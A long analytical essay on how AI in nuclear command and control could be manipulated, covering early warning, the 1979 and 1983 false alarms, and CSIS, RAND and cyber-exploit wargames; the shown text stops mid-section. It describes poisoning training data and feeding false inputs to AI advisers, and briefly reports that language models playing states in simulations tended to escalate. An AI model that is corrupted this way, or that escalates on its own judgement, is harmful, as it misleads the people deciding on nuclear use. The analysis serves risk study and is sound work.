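# Manipulation of AI in nuclear command and control: what tabletop exercises show

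## Nuclear command, the uses of AI in it, and what an exercise can show

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and systems that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack, support its leaders' decision and carry their orders to the forces. The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of this work early in the nuclear age, and nuclear-armed states are now considering artificial intelligence for more of it. Software that sorts warnings or suggests options gives an opponent a new target for manipulation. Nobody can study this in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers and governments use exercises and wargames. Participants play leaders and advisers and respond to an invented crisis in which some of their information may be false. The 2023 BOUNDAR(ies) exercise dealt directly with attacks on AI in nuclear command, while other games have approached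 the subject indirectly, through hacked command systems, deceptive outsiders or AI advisers.

How much such a game proves depends in the first place on how closely its invented system resembles a real one.

### From sensor to weapon

The American nuclear command system is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer that the Institute for Security and Technology published as groundwork for scenario exercises, cites an estimate of more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. Most of them also carry conventional military traffic, so an opponent who interferes with one for an ordinary military purpose may seem to be targeting the nuclear force.

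*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the system through an imagined first strike during a crisis between Russia and NATO. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars track the missiles. Command centres combine the data and open a series of secure conferences. The first assesses the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference coordinates the response with the president and senior commanders, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The president, who alone can order nuclear use, proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre sends that choice as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite channels at once. Crews check that the message is genuine, with two people confirming each critical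 step, and electronic locks on most weapons open only to the right code. There may be as little as 15 to 30 minutes for all of this if the attacking missile is intercontinental, and only a few minutes if it comes from a submarine or a nearby launcher.

Nuclear command and control must ensure that the weapons can always be used exactly as ordered (positive control) and never without the president's explicit authorisation (negative control). These requirements conflict because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay or block an authorised one. Hays notes that the designers of the electronic locks wanted some of that delay, to leave time for a last human check.

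Both demands concern the path from the order to the weapon, so meeting them does not protect against a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning. The codes would be correct, the crews would follow procedure, and the system would work as designed. Manipulation of warning and advice matters so much because it can lead to such an order without breaching any of the controls around the weapon.

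The main American protection here is dual phenomenology, the rule that warning of an attack must rest on at least two independent kinds of sensor. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects objects that reflect radio waves, so a fault or trick that affects one will not usually affect the other at the same time and place. Accounts differ on how early the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that a US alert requires detection by at least two different, independent sensor systems, while Hays thinks the main infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be right if the rule applies to confirming an attack but leaves commanders free to make the first telephone call.

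The rule's strength depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor has a one in a thousand chance of showing a convincing false attack in a given period. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both do so together is one in a million. But suppose both streams pass through the same data fusion software (software that combines data from several sensors into one picture), and that it has a one in ten thousand chance of producing a false attack in both. The combined risk is then about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times greater, even though neither sensor has become less reliable. An attacker would look for a shared point like this. Hays therefore wants fusion software to preserve the corroboration between independent sensors, and warns that automation tuned for speed could bypass it.

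Differences between nuclear command systems limit how far the results of an exercise based on the American model apply to other states. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia also runs a vast system dating from the Cold War with a single decision-maker at its head, while China started from a simpler base and can adopt new technology without refitting old hardware. India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised structures with command hubs close to their political centres, which raises fears that one failure could disable the whole system.

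### Four places where AI may enter

The public evidence is thin, and specialists read it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, found "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. He considered it all but certain that AI would enter indirectly, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had concluded that cutting-edge AI was very probably already being integrated, based on official statements and on OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with the American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But the companies describe those partnerships as covering research and the evaluation of nuclear risks from AI models, which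 is far from a role in command.

Shanahan's wording about intentions looks too strong. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions, under human control, and spoke of adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. His caution about deployment looks better supported. Hays reported in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work on it continued. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported in August that STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, had named the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI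 side by side in a speech, but this does not establish that AI has been added to any particular nuclear system.

Early warning has the fullest public record. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile-warning software that follows fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still called American early warning semi-automated, with humans interpreting the sensor data.

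Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Unlike a rule-based program, which gives the same output for the same input and has rules an engineer can inspect, a learning system draws its rules from data, so someone can manipulate it by corrupting that data. No public source shows that a learning system now helps to decide whether the United States is under nuclear attack.

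Decision support means software that sorts information or suggests options for a human who decides. Much of this software is old. Saltini and colleagues list programs that characterise a threat, track the readiness of forces, calculate where and when missiles will land, and lay out options for commanders. It is unknown whether any AI recommends courses of action to the people who would advise a president. Hays discusses the possibility of tools that would model an adversary's reactions almost in real time. US agencies are trying out general-purpose language models, and Shanahan is more worried that an assessment written with the help of such a model could reach nuclear planners who do not know that AI was involved. Most exercises cannot easily reproduce this situation, because the briefing tells the players about the AI.

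In conventional war, AI has advanced furthest in target identification. Hays traces this use to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance data, and Agahi reports that the US military used AI to identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. The nuclear counterpart is adaptive targeting, in which software would keep updating and ranking targets as intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to take this on, but they base this on official priorities, not on a known system. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, arguing that AI for predicting and disrupting launches before they happen is coming to the nuclear arsenal, but this is a journalist's inference from contracting records and commanders' remarks. The underlying worry is still sound, because a state that believes a rival can find its mobile launchers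 and submarines has less reason to trust that its own forces would survive a first strike.

AI could help protect the transmission of orders. Hays describes tools that could notice jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than any operator, and Scharre and Depp say work on cybersecurity for NC3 is already in progress. The rest is mostly guesswork. For example, BAE Systems is developing a data link for the US Navy, and Saltini and colleagues think its next version will probably include AI, though they acknowledge that the company doesn't mention any. Hays also warns of a danger specific to this use, that a system rerouting messages on its own could leave out a key decision-maker and so accidentally shift authority to someone else.

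Russia's Perimetr, better known in the West as Dead Hand, is the extreme case of automation in nuclear command. The system, which is of Soviet origin, is meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack on the leadership. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) say only that Perimetr "reportedly allows for some automated operations" and that its functioning remains in question. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official at the US National Security Council, cited it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a sign that the issue predates modern AI.

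McDonnell and colleagues recount a 2019 exchange in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American AI-based system of this sort, arguing that attacks now leave very little time to respond. Luke O'Brien answered that sensors and key nodes could be destroyed early in a war, so the machine would have to decide using whatever data remained. His objection also applies to deception, because an automated step removes a person who might have doubted the signal.

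### Kinds of manipulation and the four routes to harm

Five kinds of manipulation recur in the exercises.

Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from or relies on, so that its output misleads. It can begin long before a crisis. In Hays's scenario, attackers try to poison training data during months of cyberattacks before the military confrontation. Spoofing feeds a sensor or system false signals that look real. Intrusion is unauthorised entry into a network, whether to alter something, disable it or just watch. The victim often cannot tell which, and an intruder gathering intelligence may look like one preparing an attack.

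Fabricated media are false recordings, images or texts that pass for genuine ones. Shanahan's examples are a deepfake of a leader making a statement in a crisis and disinformation, written by a language model, that distorts the indicators of an attack or even a military's internal messages. Such material can influence a leader's judgement without touching any nuclear system. Jamming drowns out a signal, which takes information away when people most want it but need not deceive anyone. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026) reports that Correll warned of both in an August 2026 speech and said that AI in an adversary's hands could shorten the time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. He warned about capabilities and did not describe an attack on nuclear command.

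It also matters who carries out the manipulation. An adversary, meaning one of the nuclear-armed sides in the crisis, may want to blind the other side's radars or slow its decisions, but a nuclear war would fall on its own people too, which gives it a reason to stop short of provoking one. A third party, meaning a state or group outside the crisis that deceives or disrupts one or both sides, may want them to fight. If it succeeds in provoking them, the result is called catalytic escalation. McDonnell and colleagues point to an earlier scenario, published by Mark Fitzpatrick in 2019, in which a malevolent outsider interferes with warning systems. In such a case, the deceived side already suspects the state it is confronting and has little time to look for another culprit.

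Whoever is responsible, manipulation can damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to build up its forces in haste, by four routes:

- *False alarm believed.* Leaders accept a warning of an attack that is not happening and retaliate, or put their forces on an alert that frightens the other side. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely, and so does haste. Hays compares the danger to the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, with no deceiver involved.
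- *Real alarm dismissed.* Leaders or their software discard a genuine warning. A run of spoofed alarms could teach operators to ignore the next one, and a filter against false tracks could, after poisoning, filter out true ones.
- *Paralysis by doubt.* Leaders reach no conclusion at all, because they no longer know which source to trust. If a rival comes to expect this, it may think that a first strike would go unanswered.
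- *Delegation for fear of losing control.* Leaders who expect to lose their warning or communications hand authority in advance to junior commanders or to machines.

Delegation protects positive control but weakens negative control, and it doesn't require new technology. Hays notes that British prime ministers write letters of last resort telling submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. No public evidence suggests that American submarines carry anything similar. Perimetr, to the extent that it is automated, would delegate to a machine instead.

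A remedy for one route can open another. Officers trained to distrust the machine are less likely to believe a false alarm, but also more likely to dismiss a real one. More checks help prevent both errors, but they take time, and with too many, leaders may still be checking when the missiles land. An exercise that measures only whether players launch will miss most of these effects.

### What the different exercises can establish

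In all of these games, the designers decide in advance that the poisoning worked or that the spoofed signal got through, and the players take it from there. The players' behaviour can show a good deal about how people respond to a corrupted system, but not whether anyone could corrupt a real one. Shanahan calls exercises, wargames and tabletop simulations "crucial, yet insufficient", because no present model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. Evidence from them therefore comes in three grades that are easily confused: what players did, what they said they feared, and what the scenario writer assumed.

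A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which players take roles and respond to an invented crisis. It is good at finding gaps. For example, someone who has served in a command centre may point out that nobody would have the authority to shut off the suspect software, or that two agencies would each wait for the other to check it. It can also show which options experienced people raise and which they don't. But an exercise usually runs only once or a few times, with a facilitator who can steer the discussion and senior players to whom others defer. If the players in one session refuse to launch, nobody can tell whether the scenario, the AI or a senior player's influence caused the refusal.

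The remedy is to repeat the game with treatment groups, a method that *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) calls experimental wargaming. In a wargame, unlike a discussion, the players' decisions affect how the simulated conflict unfolds. The researcher simplifies the rules, runs the same crisis dozens or hundreds of times and changes one thing between groups, such as whether the players have an AI adviser. If the researcher assigns the versions to groups at random, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce is evidence that the change caused it.

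The number of runs needed can be calculated. Let *p* be the share of teams that escalate with the AI adviser and *q* the share that escalate without it. The estimated effect is *p* − *q*, and with *n* teams in each group its standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]. If about half the teams escalate and each group has 20 teams, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 30 points. With 200 teams in each group, that figure falls to about 10 points. Players in a team influence one another, so a hundred people in twenty teams count as only twenty observations in this calculation.

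Even a clear result is established only for the game that produced it. Rautenbach argues, plausibly, that players who face consequences over several turns behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do. But he is making the case for the method, and the simplification that allows many runs also removes much of what makes a nuclear crisis hard. A treatment effect is better evidence of which way a corrupted system pushes people than of how often a real government would be swayed.

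In a scenario workshop, experts discuss an imagined future without having to make decisions in a role. The CNA study used this method. McDonnell and colleagues first compiled the known uses of AI in American, Russian and Chinese nuclear operations, then sketched the forces each country might have around 2035, and discussed both with specialists from government, universities and think tanks in two one-day workshops. They wanted to generate detailed hypotheses about how AI might raise or lower nuclear risk, and workshops are well suited to that. If the participants agree that something is dangerous, their agreement is evidence of expert opinion but not an observation of how anyone behaves in a crisis, even an invented one.

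In the newest type of exercise, language models replace the human players. They act as states or leaders and choose their moves from a written account of the crisis. Rautenbach cites research in which such models showed a marked tendency to escalate. These simulations are easy to repeat and vary, so they can show fairly precisely how a given model behaves under given instructions. The results are direct evidence about a possible adviser, if a government used that model in that way, but weak evidence about human leaders. They also go out of date quickly, because a new model or a reworded prompt may produce different choices.

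## False alarms and the first exercises, 1979 to 2020

The Cold War's false alarms are the closest events on record to a real test of how leaders respond to a corrupted warning system. In the best-documented case, the bad data came from a simulation.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and later accounts such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified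 records with commentary, calls it a distortion. The attack data belonged to software under test on NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it had reached the display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the head of the Air Force that months of testing had failed to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The fullest official account is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, since released with its covering notes as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's system passed warnings on automatically, so the false attack also appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and a later National Security Archive posting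 gives the total as 1,400 ballistic missiles. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data were false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty leadership called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president.

Some forces moved before anyone had determined whether the warning was real. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from its base near Washington without the president or the defense secretary aboard.

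Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack would not have produced. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had recorded no launches to match the display and the radars had found none of the submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute. Brown told Carter that the conference had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, and adds that the test data ran for three. The figures may differ because the longer one runs until NORAD formally declared its confidence that no attack was under way.

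Accounts also differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. Brown wrote that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and raised no nuclear unit's alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was defending his own system, as was the US government when it gave NATO allies the same assurance in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). The telegram contains at least one error. It attributes the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that, as the Stanford scholar Scott Sagan later pointed out, never happened. Still, Brown was writing in secret to a president who could have checked his account, and his version is better supported.

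The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm probably comes from a later one. Robert Gates writes in his memoirs that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 2,200 missiles were coming. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, when another false alarm began at 2:26 in the morning. A faulty chip that night replaced zeros with twos in the count of attacking missiles, which could easily have produced a figure like 2,200.

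### Why the checks worked, and what they depended on

Brown concluded that the design of the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". This is true, but officers needed something to check the computers against. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report on the June alarms, explain that the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts, while NORAD sent the same posts its own processed version. An officer at SAC could therefore compare the output of NORAD's computers with data that had never passed through them. These direct lines kept the two-sensor check from depending on one set of computers.

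The remaining sensors reported only to NORAD. For those, the other posts had no separate view.

Brown also assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the chance of a repeat. He was right about that route, but the system produced three more false alerts in May and June 1980, and on 3 June SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the June data as false partly because the numbers followed no logical pattern and different command posts saw different attacks. Officers can recognise a random fault by this kind of incoherence. The November 1979 data came from software written to imitate a Soviet attack, so officers could rely much less on it looking absurd. Both discrepancies that Brown describes are mismatches with the sensors. A deliberate forgery would resemble the November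 data more than the June data.

The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. None of the official reassurances addresses this question. The danger is that officers would dismiss a real alarm, and the figures in the report suggest why it deserves attention. From January 1979 to June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four episodes went as far as a threat assessment conference and none went further, so the officers had a great deal of practice at identifying false warnings but none at confirming a real one.

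Four good outcomes are also weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. Even a procedure that failed half the time would get through four such episodes about once in sixteen. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan objects that the circumstances were favourable. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been in acute crisis, the officers might have been more willing to believe the display and launch bombers. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

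NORAD's staff had asked for a separate computer for testing software, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds, which contributed to the failure. After the alarms, the staff got a test facility away from the mountain. Commanders also set up a secure voice line between the centres and instructed SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Despite these changes, the GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

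Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) applies the 1979 case to armed forces that now use AI to write and analyse exercises. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer sees three consistent reports that all come from one fictional event. No such accident is on record, but the example shows how the protection of 1979 could be lost even with every sensor still in place.

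### One officer's doubt, September 1983

The Soviet case is much less well documented. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him alone with preventing a retaliatory launch. No one can know that, because the decision to retaliate was not his and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

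His doubt was valuable because his superiors had reasons to believe the warning, which would have confirmed what they already feared. The declassified American review that The World describes concluded that Soviet leaders thought the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly to strike first. Two months after the alarm, the Soviet Union put strategic nuclear forces on alert during a war scare that lasted months.

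In 1979, several command centres checked a suspect picture against working sensors, which took no special courage or insight. The outcome in 1983 seems to have depended much more on one man's temperament. An officer who trusted the equipment more, or was more afraid of being blamed for ignoring it, could have reported the same warning to his superiors as real. We cannot infer from one person's resistance to automation bias how common such resistance is.

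American test data caused the first alarm and a Soviet malfunction caused the second. Neither was a deception, which limits what they can teach about manipulation. Nobody chose when they happened, and the 1979 accident did not affect the satellites and radars. Someone who wanted a false warning to be believed would pick a crisis and try to corrupt the second source as well as the first.

### The CSIS exercises of 2019

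The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used exercises because it found the real cases few and dated. Its Project on Nuclear Issues worked with a nuclear policy group at the University of California, Berkeley, on a two-year study, *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020). The study examined whether new technology for improving situational awareness, meaning a government's knowledge of what its opponent is doing, could make a nuclear crisis worse.

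CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes eight sessions held between February and October 2019, with nearly 150 people in all. The players included former senior officials, young nuclear scholars and military operators, and the venues included a nuclear weapons laboratory and a submarine base.

Five sessions used a scenario called "Blind Spot", set in 2024. After a close encounter between Chinese and Taiwanese warships, China demands that Taiwan's navy leave the Taiwan Strait and extends the zone in which it claims the right to identify aircraft. US Navy ships near Taiwan report large errors in satellite navigation, and several American satellites stop sending images of the area. The other three sessions used "Risky Business", in which North Korea attacks a South Korean island, takes 50 marines hostage and then seizes a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. This crisis was further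 advanced than the one in "Blind Spot", and the opponent was much weaker.

Each session had two teams. A technology team, standing in for the intelligence agencies, proposed ways to fill gaps in what the US government knew. A policy team, playing the president's senior advisers, then approved or rejected each proposal and could attach conditions. The technology team could argue for its proposals but not vote on them. It could offer small satellites, crewed stealth aircraft, drones, underwater and surface vehicles, hidden ground sensors, cyber espionage and an AI application for analysis. The organisers asked everyone to assume that all of these worked and were available.

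The policy teams were far more cautious than the technologists expected. They worried more about how the other side would react to finding a sensor than about what the sensor would reveal. They approved drones in 31 of 50 votes, at nearly the same rate in both scenarios, and always limited where the drones could fly. They considered aircraft riskier than underwater vehicles, partly because a public shoot-down might force the president to respond. Stealth did not reassure them, since a secret intrusion could surprise the opponent at the worst time.

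Players approved AI analysis much more readily, five times out of six in the China scenario and three out of three in the North Korea scenario, even though CSIS found that policy teams generally mistrusted unfamiliar technology and expected it to fail. The most likely explanation is that analysis software does not cross borders and cannot be shot down. If so, players were judging tools mainly by how provocative they were, and they would readily approve a tool that could mislead its own users without provoking anyone. Nine votes by a handful of groups cannot prove this, but the pattern is worrying for anyone concerned about corrupted AI.

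The players attached conditions to the AI. Some groups required that operators already have high confidence in it and that someone test it before the crisis. Leaders could hardly meet these conditions once a crisis had begun. Another condition was to share the AI's results with allies but keep its methods secret, which would leave allies unable to check a conclusion they might have to act on.

When information was doubtful, the policy teams asked for more of it at lower risk. They pressed the technologists on what each option would add and sent them back for more "homework". In the Taiwan scenario, they also spent time considering what China meant by spoofing and jamming American systems, treating the manipulation as a message. That is reasonable if the sender is known. Because the scenario had made China responsible, the exercise could not show whether players would have suspected an outsider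 of trying to set the United States and China against each other.

The scenarios differed most over command systems. Players were generally wary of spying on anything connected with an opponent's command and control, because they could find no reliable way to separate nuclear from conventional systems. They often rejected such options even when they badly needed to know what the opponent was deciding. They were bolder against North Korea, approving cyber espionage all three times, compared with four times out of seven against China. One player called it "deeply irresponsible" not to collect everything possible on North Korea's nuclear forces, and some considered going beyond espionage to plant malicious code in its networks. These discussions were among the most contentious of the series. If North Korea had found the intruders, it might have concluded that it was about to lose control of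 its weapons.

CSIS says it did not design the sessions to produce replicable data. It also suspects that recent news swayed one group, which met after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019 and insisted on sending crewed aircraft into the contested area before any drones. Some of the North Korea figures conflict. According to the text, players never approved crewed aircraft, but the voting table records one approval in three. The policy teams' broad caution recurs across the sessions and is probably real, at least for people of this background, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

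### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. The paper studied machines that can act, unlike the earlier CSIS work on machines that provide information. It used a wargame in which both people and autonomous systems took part in a military confrontation. It focused on deterrence and escalation in conventional crises, so nuclear command was outside its main scope.

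Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they gave them more autonomy to show the opponent their resolve. But this also left humans with less control once shooting began. Such a threat can work as long as nothing goes wrong, but in the game the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Other conclusions in the study go beyond what happened in the exercise. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. They also suggest that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Both ideas are plausible, and the first is important for nuclear crises, where leaders may need to recognise a veiled offer to stop, but they remain hypotheses from an exploratory exercise. Wong and colleagues call their work an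 initial examination and recommend more games, including at the strategic level. No comparison group played the same crisis with slower, human-controlled forces, so nobody can say how much of the escalation was due to autonomy.

The game therefore bears only indirectly on nuclear stability. If autonomous forces turned a naval clash into a larger battle within minutes, leaders would have less time to check a nuclear warning, and the fighting might damage sensors and radio links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. RAND's result supports the first step, rapid escalation, but the effects on nuclear decisions and shared systems are inferred.

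### The missing test

Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) had already reported that specialists convened by RAND worried about commanders ordering strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed wrong information. The 2019 and 2020 games did not test that danger. CSIS's players voted on whether to use an AI tool but did not have to base any decisions on its output. In RAND's game, speed led to escalation without anyone having to deceive a machine.

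A direct test would have secretly corrupted the output of an AI system that leaders had come to trust, then recorded whether they looked for a source that did not depend on it. A second group using a sound system would have shown how much difference the corruption made. CSIS came closest with its Taiwan scenario, but players learned about the navigation errors and missing satellite images from the briefing. Knowing about these problems, they asked for another sensor, which leaders would have much less reason to do if the false picture seemed complete and convincing.

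## Controlled games on hacked command systems and on a rival's AI, 2018 to 2023

Researchers repeat a crisis game with different treatment groups because a single game cannot show why its players acted as they did. Between 2018 and 2023, two American research groups ran such games. One gave some teams a way to hack a rival's nuclear command, and the other varied what players knew about a rival's AI.

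Earlier games had differed too much from one another for such comparisons. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jacquelyn Schneider, the political scientist who led the hacking study, described a series of games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016 with 150 to 200 officials and experts. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players all changed over the years, so if behaviour had changed too, nobody could have told which difference caused it. But players used cyber operations in much the same way throughout, and a pattern that persists despite so many changes is probably real.

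In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) add to the usual requirements of random assignment and repetition a warning that nobody can replicate a scenario exactly if an umpire judges what each move achieves. Their game, SIGNAL, takes place among three invented countries on a map of hexagons, and its rules fix the resources each action requires and the effect it has.

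### The crisis over the Gray Region

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest controlled game on nuclear command. Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played it in teams of four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with a head of state, ministers and advisers. The neighbouring "Other State" had equal forces, including nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

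In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. It then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering a nuclear first strike.

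For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan, ticked its choices on a list of sixteen actions that included nuclear attack, and ranked its aims. Each player then filled in a survey about their reasons. The two scenarios took about three hours in total. No opponent replied and no umpire ruled on the results, so every team faced the same situation. Nothing a team did in the first scenario affected the second.

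Schneider and her colleagues randomly gave teams handouts describing a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit, a tool for attacking a weakness in software or a network, gave Our State a secret way into Other State's NC3. It had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability gave Other State the same kind of access to Our State's NC3, and it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Schneider and her colleagues also used handouts to tell teams which of the two they lacked.

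The two descriptions used nearly the same words, including the same warnings about uncertainty, so if players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's, the difference came mainly from the players rather than the wording.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. They acknowledge that such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect on players, weaker ones would have none either. That inference works only if the exploit has no effect. The exploit did change behaviour, and the game cannot show how much of the change a less reliable tool would produce.

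About 71 per cent of the players were American and 73 per cent were men. Although 56 per cent had at least fifteen years of professional experience, only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts and 15 per cent cyber experts. The players included naval officers in Argentina and Norway, Indian and Pakistani experts in Bangkok, nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories and students at MIT. The sessions listed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* add up to 117 teams. The results cover 115 teams in the first scenario and 97 in the second, because three sessions included only the first.

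### Exploits and nuclear use

Most teams were cautious. In the first scenario they relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85 per cent ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent chose a nuclear attack. One player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government.

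The handouts made a large difference to who crossed that line.

| What the team had | Teams (first / second scenario) | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27 / 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 / 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 / 23 | 28% | just over 30%, with the row below | 0% |
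| Neither | 28 / 24 | 28% | just over 30%, with the row above | 0% |

About eight teams launched nuclear attacks, and all of them had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference and the same eight teams would have attacked regardless of their handouts, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams with an exploit is (50/97) × (49/96) × … × (43/90), or about 0.4 per cent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this pattern, even though there are only eight cases.

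Other comparisons in the table are weaker. In the first scenario, about 39 per cent of teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. The standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. So could the gap between 21 and 11 per cent in nuclear attacks, which amounts to five teams against three.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the exploit's effect to overconfidence. Players most often said they had used it to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less escalatory than other options because it was covert and perhaps deniable. The exploit also encouraged further attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on NC3. Nineteen of those 39 combined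 the cyberattack with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes or special forces raids. One team that had only the exploit planned to use it, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

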